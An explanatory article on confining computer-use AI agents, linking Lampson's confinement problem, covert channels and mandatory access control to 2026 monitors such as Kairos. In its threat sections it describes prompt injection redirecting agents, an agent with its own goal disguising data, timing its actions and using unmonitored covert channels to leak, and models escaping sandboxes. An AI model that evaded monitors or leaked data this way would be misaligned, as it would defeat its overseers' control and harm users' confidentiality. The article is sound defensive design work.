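# Confining AI agents that operate graphical interfaces and read screens

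## The confinement problem and how computer-use agents work

A computer-use agent is an AI model that reads a screen, as images or structured interface data, and acts through the mouse, keyboard and clipboard as a person would. Suppose an accountant asks one to copy twelve figures from a confidential spreadsheet into a form on a supplier's website. The task requires those twelve figures to leave the machine, but other information can leave too. The agent may paste a whole column instead of one cell, or type into the wrong browser tab. The screenshots it works from show the rest of the spreadsheet, and they may be sent to the company that runs the model. The website can also observe how quickly the agent fills in the form, and that timing can carry information.

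Confinement means running a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone its user has not allowed. Containment is the broader aim of also preventing the program from having other effects outside a set boundary, such as deleting files or making unwanted purchases. The computer scientist Butler Lampson posed the confinement problem in 1973, decades before computer-use agents existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from him.

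### The agent's loop

The mechanics are simple, and the two largest American developers describe them in nearly the same way. In Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's guide for programmers, one lap goes like this:

1. The user's request goes to the model, usually followed by a screenshot. Some agents read structured data as well or instead, such as the text of a web page or the accessibility data that an operating system keeps for screen readers, with its labelled buttons and fields.
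2. The model replies with a proposed action. Anthropic offers 17 of them, among them clicking at a pair of coordinates, dragging, scrolling, typing a string, pressing a key, waiting, and zooming in on part of the screen.
3. An ordinary program on the user's side carries out the action. The model never connects to the desktop itself.
4. The same program takes a new screenshot and sends it back. The loop repeats until the model replies without proposing an action or the program reaches its limit on laps.

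The model can propose more than one action in a single pass through the loop, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. Because one batch can complete a multistep operation, Anthropic tells developers who want a human to confirm consequential steps to put the check before each action. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model write short scripts, which the user's program then runs to operate the desktop, so a single proposal can contain loops and conditions.

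When the model runs on a provider's servers, the agent sends screen contents off the machine at every step by design. A loop that keeps its history also resends old screenshots with each request, so the same confidential cells can go out many times during a long task. Anthropic leaves session storage to the customer's own environment but processes every image as part of the call. What the provider does with the images afterward depends on the contract. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for the company's strongest generally available model, use of the Fable models requires 30 days of data retention by default, for safety monitoring. OpenAI cautions that switching off its storage setting does not remove every form of retention. An accountant who wants nobody else to see the spreadsheet must therefore either run the model on a machine the firm controls or count the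 provider among the permitted recipients.

Data can also leave through a form. Under OpenAI's guidance, typing sensitive information into a form counts as transmission, even if no one submits the form.

By late 2026 these agents do a good deal of ordinary office work. OpenAI's launch announcement of September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists uses including filling in online forms, updating customer records, organising a calendar and installing software. On part of version 2.1 of OSWorld, a family of tests built from tasks in real desktop applications, Anthropic reports a score of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, against 81.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Partial credit can make an agent look more capable than it is, though. A leaderboard kept by Steel.dev lists the earlier Fable 5.1 at 77.9% with partial credit on version 2.0 and 41.7% under strict grading, in a run for which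 Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) graded the intermediate steps of more than 300 tasks and found misplaced clicks among the characteristic failures. Misplaced clicks matter for confinement as well as for scores, because a click acts on whatever is under the pointer.

### Lampson's leaks

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a program, the service, that belongs to someone else, and gives it data to work on. Designers already knew how to stop the service from reading or changing anything the customer had not granted, but it could still do its job badly or pass the customer's data to its owner. Lampson set bad work aside because it has no general technical cure short of certifying the program, and because wrong answers at least give the customer evidence of a problem, while a leak generally leaves no sign.

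The guarantee he wanted covers arbitrary programs: any program, once confined, is unable to leak. He did not ask that every program still work under confinement, and the system may well trap one that misbehaves. To build intuition he listed ways out, numbered from zero:

0. The service remembers the data and hands it over when its owner next calls it.
1. The service writes the data to a permanent file in the owner's directory.
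2. The service creates a temporary file, which no system can reasonably forbid, and gives the owner access. The owner reads it before the job ends and the file disappears.
3. The service sends a message to one of the owner's running programs through the system's ordinary messaging facility.
4. The service encodes data in its bill, since the owner must get a copy. A restricted format for bills cuts this to a few bits or tens of bits, but not to zero.
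5. The service opens and closes a file that the owner is allowed to write. If the system refuses to let one program write a file while another is reading it, the owner can find out by trying whether the file is open. Each try yields one bit.
6. The service varies how heavily it computes or uses the disk, and another program running at the same time observes the change in the machine's performance. This channel is noisy and may be very slow, but information theory supplies codes that get a message through as long as the effect is not exactly zero.

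The last two, which Lampson credited to A. G. Fraser of Bell Laboratories, are the troublesome ones. The service only reads a file it is allowed to read, or only computes, without writing the data anywhere or sending anything to anyone.

Lampson sorted the examples into three classes. *Storage* is any state kept by the supervisor (the operating system, in today's terms) that the service can alter and an unconfined program can read. This class includes all the examples except the bill and the system load. *Legitimate channels* are outputs that the service must be allowed to produce but that can carry extra information, such as the bill. *Covert channels*, in his sense, are things not intended for information transfer, such as the system load.

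Later writers defined these categories differently, so the 1973 note can be confusing to read beside newer work. In the usage that prevailed, a covert channel is any path that carries information against the system's security policy, usually through something not meant for communication. The two kinds are storage channels, in which one process changes a stored state and another observes it, and timing channels, in which one process affects how long something takes for another. Lampson's file that is open or shut would now be called a covert storage channel, and his varying load a covert timing channel.

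The UT Austin lecture *Covert Channels II* describes an even simpler storage channel. A program without clearance requests a restricted resource and receives one of two refusals, "not found" or "access denied". A program with clearance controls which one by changing the status of the resource, and so passes one bit per request, even though every request fails as the rules require. With this sort of case in mind, Millen (1987) explained that covert channels turn up in systems whose access rules look airtight because the rules govern storage objects, while a computer holds other sources of information, including the error messages that deny access. Wray (1992) discussed channels that do not clearly belong to either of the two categories, so anyone taking an inventory should not assume that they cover every channel.

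The most exact definition of a covert channel is one of five in the National Computer Security Center's *Covert Channel Analysis Guideline*, a US government manual from 1993. It considers a security policy model M and its implementation in an operating system, I(M). A potential communication between two running programs, I(A) and I(B), is covert if and only if M forbids all communication between the corresponding subjects, A and B. Whether a path is covert therefore depends on the policy. Every path between two programs is covert if the policy forbids all flow between them, but some of those paths become authorised if it permits messages from the first to the second. Under this definition, nothing the accountant's agent does is covert until somebody has specified which information may go where, in rules that neither users nor their programs can change (mandatory access control).

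### Lampson's rules, and why he doubted them

Lampson first required a confined program to be memoryless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next. He thought most systems of the time made this easy to enforce. A memoryless program is confined if it also makes no calls on any other program, a rule he named *total isolation*.

He immediately dismissed this as impractical. He used "call" to mean any transfer of control that the confined program causes, including every request to the operating system. The open-file example shows that harmless-looking requests can leak information. The load example is worse, because the program doesn't need to request anything explicitly. Input and output, moving memory pages to and from disk, and sharing processor time all involve the supervisor implicitly, and a program could hardly run without them.

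His second rule, *transitivity*, loosens the first. A confined program may call others, but any program it calls must be either trusted or confined. The scheme therefore depends on the supervisor, which cannot itself be confined. The customer has to trust it not to leak the data or help a confined program leak it.

A system's trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for its security policy to hold. A reference monitor is the part that checks every access. The DoD Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*, the American criteria for evaluating secure systems, take the idea of a reference monitor from a 1972 study for the US Air Force. The study set three requirements for the checking mechanism: it must be tamperproof, it must be invoked for every access, and it must be small enough that people can analyze and test it and be sure the analysis and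 tests are complete.

Lampson's last two leaks, however, get past a reference monitor, which checks accesses. So he asked more of a trustworthy supervisor, which had to list every channel and then block each one. He called the number of channels "surprisingly large, but certainly not infinite". He thought storage channels were fairly straightforward to block. In the open-file case, the supervisor can quietly give the confined program its own copy of the file whenever someone else wants to write to it, so the write is never refused. Finding all the storage was harder, because in any system of even moderate complexity, he wrote, there is "not likely to be any rigorous way of identifying every channel". He assumed that his own examples covered the range, and acknowledged that this was enough only for a plausibility argument.

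For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed *masking*, which lets the caller determine everything the confined program feeds into them. The customer therefore writes the bill, just as with a purchase order, though Lampson admitted that the idea sounds absurd. The vendor publishes its prices, the customer computes the total, and the vendor may decline the order. Masking also requires *enforcement*, meaning that the supervisor must make the program's input to covert channels match what the caller specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or generating otherwise unnecessary disk activity.

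That can take a lot of resources. If the customer is willing to accept some leakage, Lampson wrote, it takes fewer resources to bound the capacity of the covert channels, meaning the most information they can carry per second. He described this option in a single sentence and gave no figure for how much leakage a customer should accept.

### Customer, service and owner at a desktop

In Lampson's terms, the user is most naturally the customer, the agent the service, and some outside party the owner. The first two fit reasonably well. However, a cautious customer grants access only to the items the job needs, whereas a user who shows an agent the desktop grants access to whatever is on it. The agent usually also gets ambient authority, the permissions a program holds merely because of the account it runs under. The agent is also not reliably memoryless. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduced a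 way for its Codex software to keep notes after the model's working context fills up and to search the earlier material. In the local setup that OpenAI describes for developers, screenshots saved on the host machine stay there until somebody removes them.

The 1973 confinement problem fits hosted models poorly in its treatment of the service's owner. It sought to keep the user's data from the owner, but the owner of a hosted model receives the screen as a condition of service. If the user accepts that, the outside party is instead the website's operator, another program on the same machine, or a stranger who has written something on a page that the agent will visit.

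Lampson's note has no counterpart to the outsider who attacks an agent through prompt injection, which means placing text or images where the agent will read them so that it follows the attacker's instructions. Anthropic states that Claude in some circumstances follows commands found in content even when they conflict with the user's, despite training against this and automatic scanning of screenshots. Lampson's dishonest service was written to serve its owner's purpose, whereas an injected agent is redirected partway through a job by someone who never touched its code. A model with aims of its own would be closer to the 1973 case, except that there need not be an owner waiting for the data. Information flowing into an agent therefore matters as much as information flowing out. The 1993 manual describes a similar problem in an accounts-payable program, where hidden code takes forbidden input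 from a less trusted user and prints cheques that should not have been approved.

The agent's loop has a natural place for a reference monitor, between the proposed action and its execution, because a program on the user's side handles every action. But some actions are hard for the monitor to judge. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that a command to send an email has a clear meaning, while a click at given coordinates might log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what the screen shows at that moment. A check can still work on a page known in advance. One of OpenAI's sample programs permits only a left click inside the outline of a single control, and checks the position again just before clicking in case the page has moved. On an unfamiliar website, the monitor has no such outline to check against.

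Masking is also difficult when the agent writes free text. The accountant could, in principle, fix the twelve values and their fields beforehand and have the monitor reject anything else, much as Lampson's customer computes the bill. A user who asks for a summary of the spreadsheet or a polite reply to the supplier cannot do that, because the user does not yet know what the words will be. Lampson could reduce a bill to a few bits, but an agent that chooses every word of a paragraph can convey far more.

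## Drawing the boundary: what is confined, from whom, and on which machine

Lampson's customer already knew which data were secret and whom to keep them from. The accountant has to decide both, and also choose a machine for the agent to run on, before a monitor has a policy to enforce.

### What to protect, and what counts as the agent

The agent may send the twelve figures to the supplier, but not the other cells, the accountant's email, saved passwords or anything in the next window. Confinement should cover actions as well as information, so the agent should not alter the spreadsheet, submit a second form or accept new terms of business on the firm's behalf.

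The supplier is authorised to receive only twelve numbers, so a rule that just allows or blocks its website cannot express the policy. Other unwanted receivers include other websites, other programs on the machine and the agent's own later sessions. Cloud sessions of Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, use the same memory as the user's ordinary chats, according to the company's help page *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork* (current in November 2026). Anthropic excludes some information from that memory, such as financial account numbers, but the exclusions it names would not cover a supplier's prices. What the agent learns from the spreadsheet could therefore appear in a later conversation.

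*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary around the agent's model, tools, memory and every process it starts, treating them as one unit. This is because a monitor that watches only tool calls detects the actions the agent declares but misses what a script does after the agent writes and starts it. A monitor placed further out detects file operations and network requests however the agent produced them.

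The boundary for a desktop agent must be wider still. The accountant already had the spreadsheet program open when the agent started, but the program acts on the agent's clicks with its own permissions, so under Lampson's transitivity rule it must be either trusted or confined. Some programs have broad permissions. *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*, Anthropic's October 2026 instructions for its programming agent Claude Code, describes a warning, shown before a user approves a terminal or code editor, that approval is equivalent to shell access, the ability to run any command. Approving Finder, the Mac's file manager, lets the agent read or write any file.

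### Three threats

The agent may be misled by what it reads, pursue something its user did not ask for, or make a mistake. A boundary that works against one of these can be nearly useless against another.

An attacker using prompt injection needs the agent to read the planted text and usually needs somewhere to receive the result. A boundary can prevent either, by keeping the agent off the open web while confidential data are on the screen or by limiting where it can send data. Hempel and colleagues assume that a misled agent obeys the injected instructions fully but does not disguise the data it sends. Under that assumption, a monitor can catch a password or an unfamiliar address by comparing text.

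An agent pursuing its own goal may disguise the data so that the comparison fails. It can also wait for a better moment to act. Filtering what it reads helps little, because it doesn't need an attacker's text to misbehave. Covert channels matter most in this case, since the agent can choose any path that isn't monitored. A boundary helps if it holds regardless of what the agent does.

An agent that makes a mistake isn't trying to evade its confinement. But when it pastes the whole column into the supplier's form, it is using a permitted program to take a permitted kind of action on a permitted site, so even perfect isolation of the machine would let the column through. Isolation also wouldn't stop the agent from carelessly overwriting a file inside the machine. Showing the agent less, checking the content of what leaves and keeping backups help more against mistakes.

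### Places to run an agent

The table lists the usual arrangements. Cookies are small records that let a website recognise a browser that has already signed in. A container is a group of programs that has its own view of files and the network but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel.

| Where the agent runs | Screen and clipboard | Logins and cookies | Files | Network |
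|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own desktop | The user's | The user's, in any signed-in browser it operates | Whatever the approved applications can open | The user's |
| A separate account on the same machine | Its own | Its own | Folders the user grants, plus any open to all accounts | The same machine's |
| A container | Its own, on a virtual display | None until someone supplies them | Folders the user connects | The host's, unless rules restrict it |
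| A virtual machine | Its own | None until someone supplies them | Folders the user connects | The host's, unless rules restrict it |
| A remote browser or cloud PC | Its own, on another company's hardware | None until someone signs in | Uploads, plus whatever the signed-in account can reach | The hosting company's |

A single setting can weaken any of these boundaries. For example, a virtual machine that shares its clipboard with the user's desktop is less isolated from that desktop than the user intended.

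Running the agent on the user's own desktop sacrifices the least usefulness, since the files, logins and half-finished work are already there, but it also offers the weakest boundary. Anthropic's help page says there is "no sandbox between Claude and your applications". Claude asks before it first uses each application, and Anthropic blocks some, such as trading platforms, by default. But approval covers an application rather than an action, and Anthropic warns elsewhere that the clicking and typing happen without the permission checks that apply to Cowork's other tools. Claude's actions can also affect applications the user hasn't approved. If Claude clicks a link in an approved email program, the link may open in Chrome even though the user never approved Chrome. Anthropic can keep Claude from seeing the Chrome window, but it can't stop the link from opening. The company advises against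 using the feature for financial accounts, legal documents or medical records.

Claude Code goes somewhat further by hiding unapproved applications while the agent works and limiting screen control of browsers to viewing. An agent under those rules could look at the supplier's form but would need a separate browser tool to fill it in.

According to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, as of May 2026, Codex on a Mac cannot automate terminals or itself, because doing so could bypass its security policies, and it cannot approve the Mac's own security prompts. It can work in pages where the user is signed in, and the website may treat its clicks as the user's. The sandbox that limits Codex's shell commands and direct file edits does not limit what it does through a desktop application. A user could easily set a strict sandbox, turn on screen control and wrongly assume the sandbox limits that too.

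As a compromise, Microsoft gives the agent a separate account on the same machine. Its *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an "agent workspace", offered to people testing early versions of Windows, in which the agent has its own account and desktop and works alongside the user. Microsoft cites both injected instructions and the model's own errors as reasons for caution. With the user's consent, the agent can read and write six folders, including Documents and Downloads. The consent covers all six together, so an accountant who grants access for one spreadsheet also grants access to everything else in those folders. The agent can also use any application installed for all users. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) commits Microsoft to defending the boundaries beneath the workspace under its usual criteria for security fixes, which is a firmer promise than a model's training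 can support.

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (June 2026) extends the approach with Microsoft Execution Containers, which let a developer write one policy and apply it to several kinds of isolation. One kind, session isolation, separates the agent from the user's desktop, clipboard and input devices. However, Microsoft planned to support only non-interactive sessions at first, which are of little use to an agent that has to see the screen and click. *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, October 2026) reported that the containers had reached general availability.

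Anthropic and OpenAI recommend that developers who build their own agents use more isolation than the companies' desktop products provide. Anthropic suggests a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges and no access to sensitive data such as login details. Its sample environment is a small Linux desktop in a container, with a virtual display and office software installed. OpenAI recommends using an isolated browser or virtual machine with a fresh browser profile and limited network access, and keeping passwords out of page text and screenshots.

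The choice between a container and a virtual machine is mostly a tradeoff between resource use and strength of isolation. A flaw in the shared kernel can let an agent out of a container, while a virtual machine takes more memory and longer to copy. Microsoft plans a lighter virtual machine for agents that handle sensitive data, and cites research on language models' growing ability to escape sandboxes. Both options are inconvenient because the user has to put in every file and login the task needs, and the isolation doesn't protect anything inside. If an accountant copies an entire workbook into a virtual machine, the rest of the computer is protected, but the agent can still reach parts of the workbook that the task doesn't need.

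A remote browser shares nothing with the user's machine until somebody uploads a file or signs in. In May 2026, Google's *Computer Use* described a remote browser, then in preview, that runs in a container on Google's servers. A developer's program controls it, and a person can watch a live view. This separation also limits what an agent can do. According to Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs*, as it stood in June 2026, Microsoft's hosted browser cannot reach a company's internal resources, and Microsoft does not recommend it for production use. Microsoft's pool of cloud PCs can reach those resources through a work account linked to services such as SharePoint, where firms store shared documents. Microsoft points out that the damage from a compromised cloud PC stays within a disposable machine, but this does not protect the documents the account can open.

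### How much authority goes unused

An agent on an ordinary desktop has all the ambient authority of the user's account. In *TClone* (May 2026), Huang, Asch and colleagues measured how much of that authority office tasks use by recording both an agent, Agent S3, and people performing tasks from OSWorld. The unrestricted machine offered more than 400 system calls, the requests a program can make to the kernel, and more than 100,000 files. The tasks used roughly a quarter of the calls and touched orders of magnitude fewer files than were available.

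The figure for files is more useful for confidentiality. An agent limited to a quarter of the system calls can still leak data, because nearly every office task needs to open files and use the network. Blocking the other three quarters mainly gives the agent fewer ways to attack the kernel and break out. Allowing only the calls and files measured in use may also be too strict, since a task that goes wrong may need others that a smooth run never touches.

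TClone copies a live desktop into separate branches, each with its own display, clipboard and input, so an agent can work in one while the user continues in another. Huang and colleagues record what each application accesses when a person operates it, and use that record as the list of what the agent's branch may use. The agent can't contribute to the list. They acknowledge that the recordings are incomplete, because agents also run scripts and automation tools that people don't use directly, and that installing software or changing system settings needs a separate policy.

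Branches help most against mistakes. The user can discard a branch in which the agent damaged a file and keep one in which it did the job. TClone cannot undo an email or a payment, so Huang and colleagues suggest restricting the network or asking for approval before such actions take effect outside the branch. Their experiments measured speed and memory use, not resistance to attack. Tasks finished up to 1.9 times as fast as with full virtual machine copies, which makes it realistic to create a new branch for each risky step.

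### Kairos and its assumptions

Kairos, published in October 2026, is a reference monitor for coding agents. It runs the agent in a small virtual machine and mediates three channels: files in the working folder, the network, and the terminal through which the user gives the task and receives the answer. The monitor can release an effect, refuse it or hold it. A held file change goes into a copy that only the agent sees. While a network request is held, the agent continues with a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, it waits for the decision.

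Holding the agent's changes helps because an attack often looks harmless at the start. In an example from Hempel and colleagues, an outside guide leads the agent to install a script that runs whenever it saves a version of its code, as many legitimate projects do. When the agent later saves a version, the script tries to send out a private key. The policy blocks the transmission, and a second model reviews the whole sequence and discards the script before it reaches the user's real folder.

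On AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, Kairos cut the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, while the agent completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, compared with 82.7% with no defence. A stricter version that refused everything the written policy could not clear completed only 42.7%. On a different test, 8.8% of attacks still succeeded when the attacker kept rewriting the injections. These results concern the decisions about what to release. The tests simulate their tools in memory, so there was no virtual machine boundary to attack, and the case for that boundary rests on the design.

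That design guarantees that every effect leaving the confined environment passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold whether the agent is prompt-injected, misaligned or mistaken, provided that three assumptions are true.

Hempel and colleagues assume that the mediated channels are the only ones. They set aside covert channels and escape from the virtual machine, so their guarantee doesn't cover Lampson's example of a program leaking data by varying the system load. The gap is wider for a desktop agent, because the three mediated channels don't include the screen or the clipboard. If the virtual machine shares a clipboard with the user's desktop, the assumption is false. Hempel and colleagues also exclude harm from the text of the agent's answer, although a user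 may well paste that answer into an email.

They treat the link to the model's provider as internal and assume that the provider does not collude with the attacker. The monitor decrypts and logs this traffic but lets all of it through. A coding agent sends source code and command output over this link, while an agent that reads screens sends every screenshot, which is probably the largest flow of data in the system. The assumption does not cover data the provider retains, a break-in at the provider, or anything its servers do for the model directly, such as a web search. Running the model inside the virtual machine removes the need for the assumption, but limits the firm to models it can host.

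The remaining assumption is that the host machine and the monitor are trustworthy and work correctly. This excludes flaws in the virtual machine software and human error, such as accidentally connecting a test environment to the internet. The monitor also cannot observe passwords stored inside the virtual machine until the agent tries to use them over the network.

### A boundary for the spreadsheet task

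For the accountant, a boundary statement might run as follows.

1. The agent consists of the model, the program that carries out its actions, its notes, any script it writes, and the browser and spreadsheet program it operates. Everything except the model runs in a virtual machine made for this job.
2. The virtual machine receives a read-only sheet with the twelve figures, which an ordinary program extracts from the workbook, and a fresh browser profile signed in to the supplier's site. The workbook stays outside.
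3. The supplier may receive the twelve values, each in its named field, once. Anything else the agent types into the site counts as a leak, even if nobody submits the form.
4. The model's provider receives the screenshots, on retention terms the firm has accepted. The statement names it as a permitted receiver and does not count it as internal.
5. Nobody else receives anything. The virtual machine shares no clipboard or folders with the accountant's desktop, its network reaches only the supplier and the provider, and the accountant deletes it, with the agent's notes, when the job ends.
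6. The only lasting effect is one submitted form, which the accountant approves after comparing the values with the workbook.
7. The firm trusts the host machine, the virtual machine software and the program that checks each action.
8. The supplier can observe the order and speed of the agent's typing. The firm knows this and has not yet put a limit on it.

Much of the protection comes from the second clause, because the agent cannot leak a column that isn't there, whether through a stray click or an instruction hidden on the supplier's page. Someone has to write the program that prepares the sheet, which is reasonable for a form the firm fills in every month but hardly worth it for one it fills in once. If the agent must find the figures in the workbook, the workbook has to go inside the boundary, and keeping the other cells from the supplier then depends on checking every value the agent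 types.

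## Setting rules the agent cannot change: mandatory access control and its history

The accountant's boundary statement needs a mechanism to enforce it. The file permissions on an ordinary computer are poorly suited to this because they are discretionary, which means that the user and any program acting for the user can change them.

Gligor (1993) explained in the government manual *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* that an operating system with only discretionary rules cannot tell whether a program acting for a user is releasing that user's information legitimately. A Trojan horse, a program with a hidden function that its user would not have chosen, can send private data out through ordinary files and messages, and the system will permit every request. Gligor concluded that looking for covert channels in such a system is pointless, because a Trojan horse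 doesn't need them.

An agent running under the accountant's account has the powers of a Trojan horse even if nobody has tampered with it. If text on a web page leads it to email the workbook to a stranger, the operating system allows it, because the request comes from the accountant's account and the file belongs to the accountant. Studying what the agent's typing speed might reveal would be wasted effort while that route is open.

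Permission prompts have the same weakness if the agent can click on them. OpenAI bars Codex from approving the Mac's own security prompts, which takes one such decision away from the agent. Mandatory access control applies this restriction more generally, with rules that neither users nor their programs can change. Gligor still saw a use for discretionary rules, which protect users from one another as long as their software is trustworthy. Mandatory rules don't eliminate covert channels, since some exist under any policy, but they close the easy routes, which makes the remaining ones worth finding.

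### Bell-LaPadula and Biba

David Bell and Leonard LaPadula wrote the best-known mandatory rules in 1973 at MITRE, a research organisation working for the US Air Force. Under these rules, every running program (a subject) and every file, message or device (an object) has a confidentiality label, written *c* below. Kenneth Biba later devised matching rules for integrity, written *i*, which is how far a program or its data can be trusted.

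| Model | A subject *s* may read an object *o* if | A subject *s* may write to an object *o* if |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula | *c(s)* ≥ *c(o)*: no reading up | *c(o)* ≥ *c(s)*: no writing down |
| Biba | *i(o)* ≥ *i(s)*: no reading down | *i(s)* ≥ *i(o)*: no writing up |

The rule against writing down, called the *-property (star property), guards against Trojan horses. In an example from Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction* (2005), an attacker plants a macro in a Confidential document and persuades a user with Top Secret clearance to open it. If the user's word processor runs at Top Secret, the macro can read the user's secrets but cannot write them into the attacker's Confidential files. If it runs at Confidential, the macro can write to those files but cannot read the secrets.

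Labels can also include compartments, which separate information of the same sensitivity. Bellovin (2005) compares labels of the form ⟨*L*, *C*⟩, where *L* is a level and *C* a set of compartments, as follows: *S* ≥ *O* if and only if *L*<sub>S</sub> ≥ *L*<sub>O</sub> and *C*<sub>S</sub> ⊇ *C*<sub>O</sub>. If the accountant's firm made each client a compartment, an agent working for one client could not read another client's files, even though both clients' files are Confidential.

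A looser version of Biba's read rule lets a subject read less trusted data but then lowers the subject's integrity level to match that data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies this version to agents, so a model that has read untrusted data may no longer authorise a high-integrity action.

Suppose the accountant's workbook is labeled Confidential and Trusted, the supplier's page is labeled Public and Untrusted, and the agent starts with the workbook's label. The agent may read both, but reading the page lowers the agent's integrity label to Untrusted. It cannot type into the page, because that would be writing down in confidentiality, and it can no longer alter the workbook, because that would be writing up in integrity. It can now write only to something both Confidential and Untrusted, such as a scratch file.

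These rules stop the agent from leaking an extra column or obeying an injected instruction to change the workbook. They also stop it from doing its job, since the twelve figures can't reach the form. Someone has to supply a trusted program that is allowed to break the rule, and that program must check the twelve values and relabel them Public. *Computer Security and the U.S. Military* (1997), a history by Donald MacKenzie and Garrel Pottinger, describes the need for such "trusted subjects" as one reason security was harder to analyse formally than it first appeared.

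Labels are harder to use with language models because tracking individual values through a model's inference is, according to Hempel and colleagues, an open problem. Kairos therefore requires that when the agent writes to a location, that location inherits the highest confidentiality and the lowest integrity of everything the agent read beforehand. The requirement holds across sessions, so the agent cannot remove a label by saving a note and reading it back later. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) warns that merging labels this way can quickly make an agent's label too restrictive. The problem is probably worst for an agent that reads screens, because a single screenshot can show a confidential workbook, an inbox and a stranger's web page together.

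### Lipner's finding on storage and time

In 1975 Steven Lipner compared the military rules with Lampson's list of leaks. According to Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels*, he saw that both had the aim of stopping information flow, and that the *-property appeared to solve the confinement problem for storage channels. Designers would have to identify every object that can hold information, which he thought difficult but possible. They could then close storage channels and Lampson's legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency. His claim about legitimate channels does not extend to an agent's free text.

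Lipner was much less hopeful about channels that depend on time. Closing them seemed to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Portland State University, 2007). One idea was to give each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, so that other programs can't affect the reading. But people have a sense of time outside the system, and the supplier's web server has its own clock. Lipner thought it might be impossible to close these channels completely where programs share physical resources.

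Lipner also mentioned the high-water mark, a rule that gives a new file the label of the most secret thing its creator has read. In an informal MIT memo, *A Note on Lipner's Comment on the Confinement Problem*, Saltzer (1975) pointed out that this rule can itself open a storage channel, because the number of new files can carry a message if less trusted programs can detect them. The *-property appeared to prevent this, so Saltzer suggested renaming it the "confinement property". Kairos's labels accumulate in a similar way, so a designer who borrows them should also hide the agent's new files from less trusted programs.

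### From Multics to the evaluation classes

An Air Force computing centre in the Pentagon wanted programmers with Secret clearances to use the same machine as analysts with Top Secret data. The centre bought Multics, a time-sharing system from MIT and Honeywell, under a contract that called for adding MITRE's rules, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). A more ambitious project to rebuild Multics around a small security kernel, which would have been a true reference monitor, had lost its funding by 1976.

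At about that time, Bob Mullen, an engineer at Honeywell, showed that programs could pass information to each other without breaking the mandatory rules. Van Vleck (1990), in *Timing Channels*, recalls telling Mullen, a colleague, that timing channels were too slow and noisy to matter. A few days later Mullen demonstrated two programs on a busy Multics machine at MIT. Text typed into the first appeared in the second a few seconds later, with an occasional wrong letter. The first program affected how long the second had to wait for parts of a shared public file, and the mandatory rules allowed everything either program did. Van Vleck wrote that closing every such channel would require extra disk reads and leaving the processor idle when it could have been running less secret work.

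Van Vleck proposed that people examine each program for Trojan horses before the system lets it run at a given level. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a large language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than readable code. The agent therefore has to run as an untrusted program, subject to the rules.

The Department of Defense published the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book, in August 1983 and made it a department standard, with a few changes, in December 1985. Division C required only discretionary control. Mandatory rules began at class B1, which insiders called "training wheels", and the three classes above it required much stronger evidence. The counts in the table come from Lipner's history and include repeat evaluations of the same product.

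| Class | Main requirements | Search for covert channels | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B2 | Mandatory rules over every resource a program can reach, directly or indirectly; a formal model of the policy; a trusted path for login | Storage channels | 6 |
| B3 | A trusted computing base stripped of code that security does not need, and simple enough to analyse and test; a trusted path whenever person and system need a sure connection | Storage and timing channels | 5 |
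| A1 | The same functions as B3, with a formal specification of the design that the developer shows to be consistent with the policy model | The same, using formal methods | 4 |

For all three classes, the developer also had to measure or estimate the bandwidth of each channel found. A trusted path is a link between a person and the system that no other program can imitate or intercept. Without one, an agent that controls the mouse and draws windows could fake an approval prompt or answer a real one.

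### What LOCK cost, and why so few followed

LOCK was a US government project to build a system that met or exceeded A1. In *Cost Profile of a Highly Assured, Secure Operating System*, Smith (2001) used the project's time records to calculate the cost of assurance. Development from 1987 to 1992 cost about $23 million. Writing formal specifications and proofs, and matching them to the code, added 58% to the cost of developing the security-critical software. All the high-assurance work, including that on encryption, added 26% to the cost of the programme.

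The formal methods work on LOCK found 68% of the security flaws detected in its critical mechanisms. But when the developers turned LOCK into a product, a guard for military email, formal methods could have found only 14% of all the flaws they detected. Proofs help with properties that somebody has formalised. In an office agent, the formal part might be the rule on who may receive a value, while many failures would come from misread screens and badly chosen labels.

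LOCK used a separate processor to make security decisions and ran at about 97% of the speed of the vendor's ordinary system, against a target of 80%, so speed was not the obstacle. Its trusted computing base came to 115,887 lines of code, though fewer than 1,000 ran in the most privileged mode. LOCK had no windows or graphics, so these figures do not include the code and processing time that a labelled window system would add.

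Smith counts three products that completed an A1 evaluation, and LOCK is not among them. Lipner reports 76 evaluations from 1984 to 1998, of which 15 were at B2 or above and 32 at C2, a discretionary class. He attributes the shortage of high-level evaluations mainly to weak demand. Digital Equipment cancelled the last high-security evaluation by a major vendor in 1990 for lack of a market. IBM built a B2 version of one operating system, then stopped selling it and gave it away. Commercial customers would not use mandatory controls, although the government had expected them to want such controls.

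The rules were also awkward to work under. A naval experiment with military email found that a system based on Bell-LaPadula was almost unusable when people had to handle messages at several security levels. Designers made such systems usable by exempting trusted programs from the rules, which weakened the mathematical guarantee. The email experiment may be the closest precedent for an office agent, which reads confidential files and writes to outsiders in the same session.

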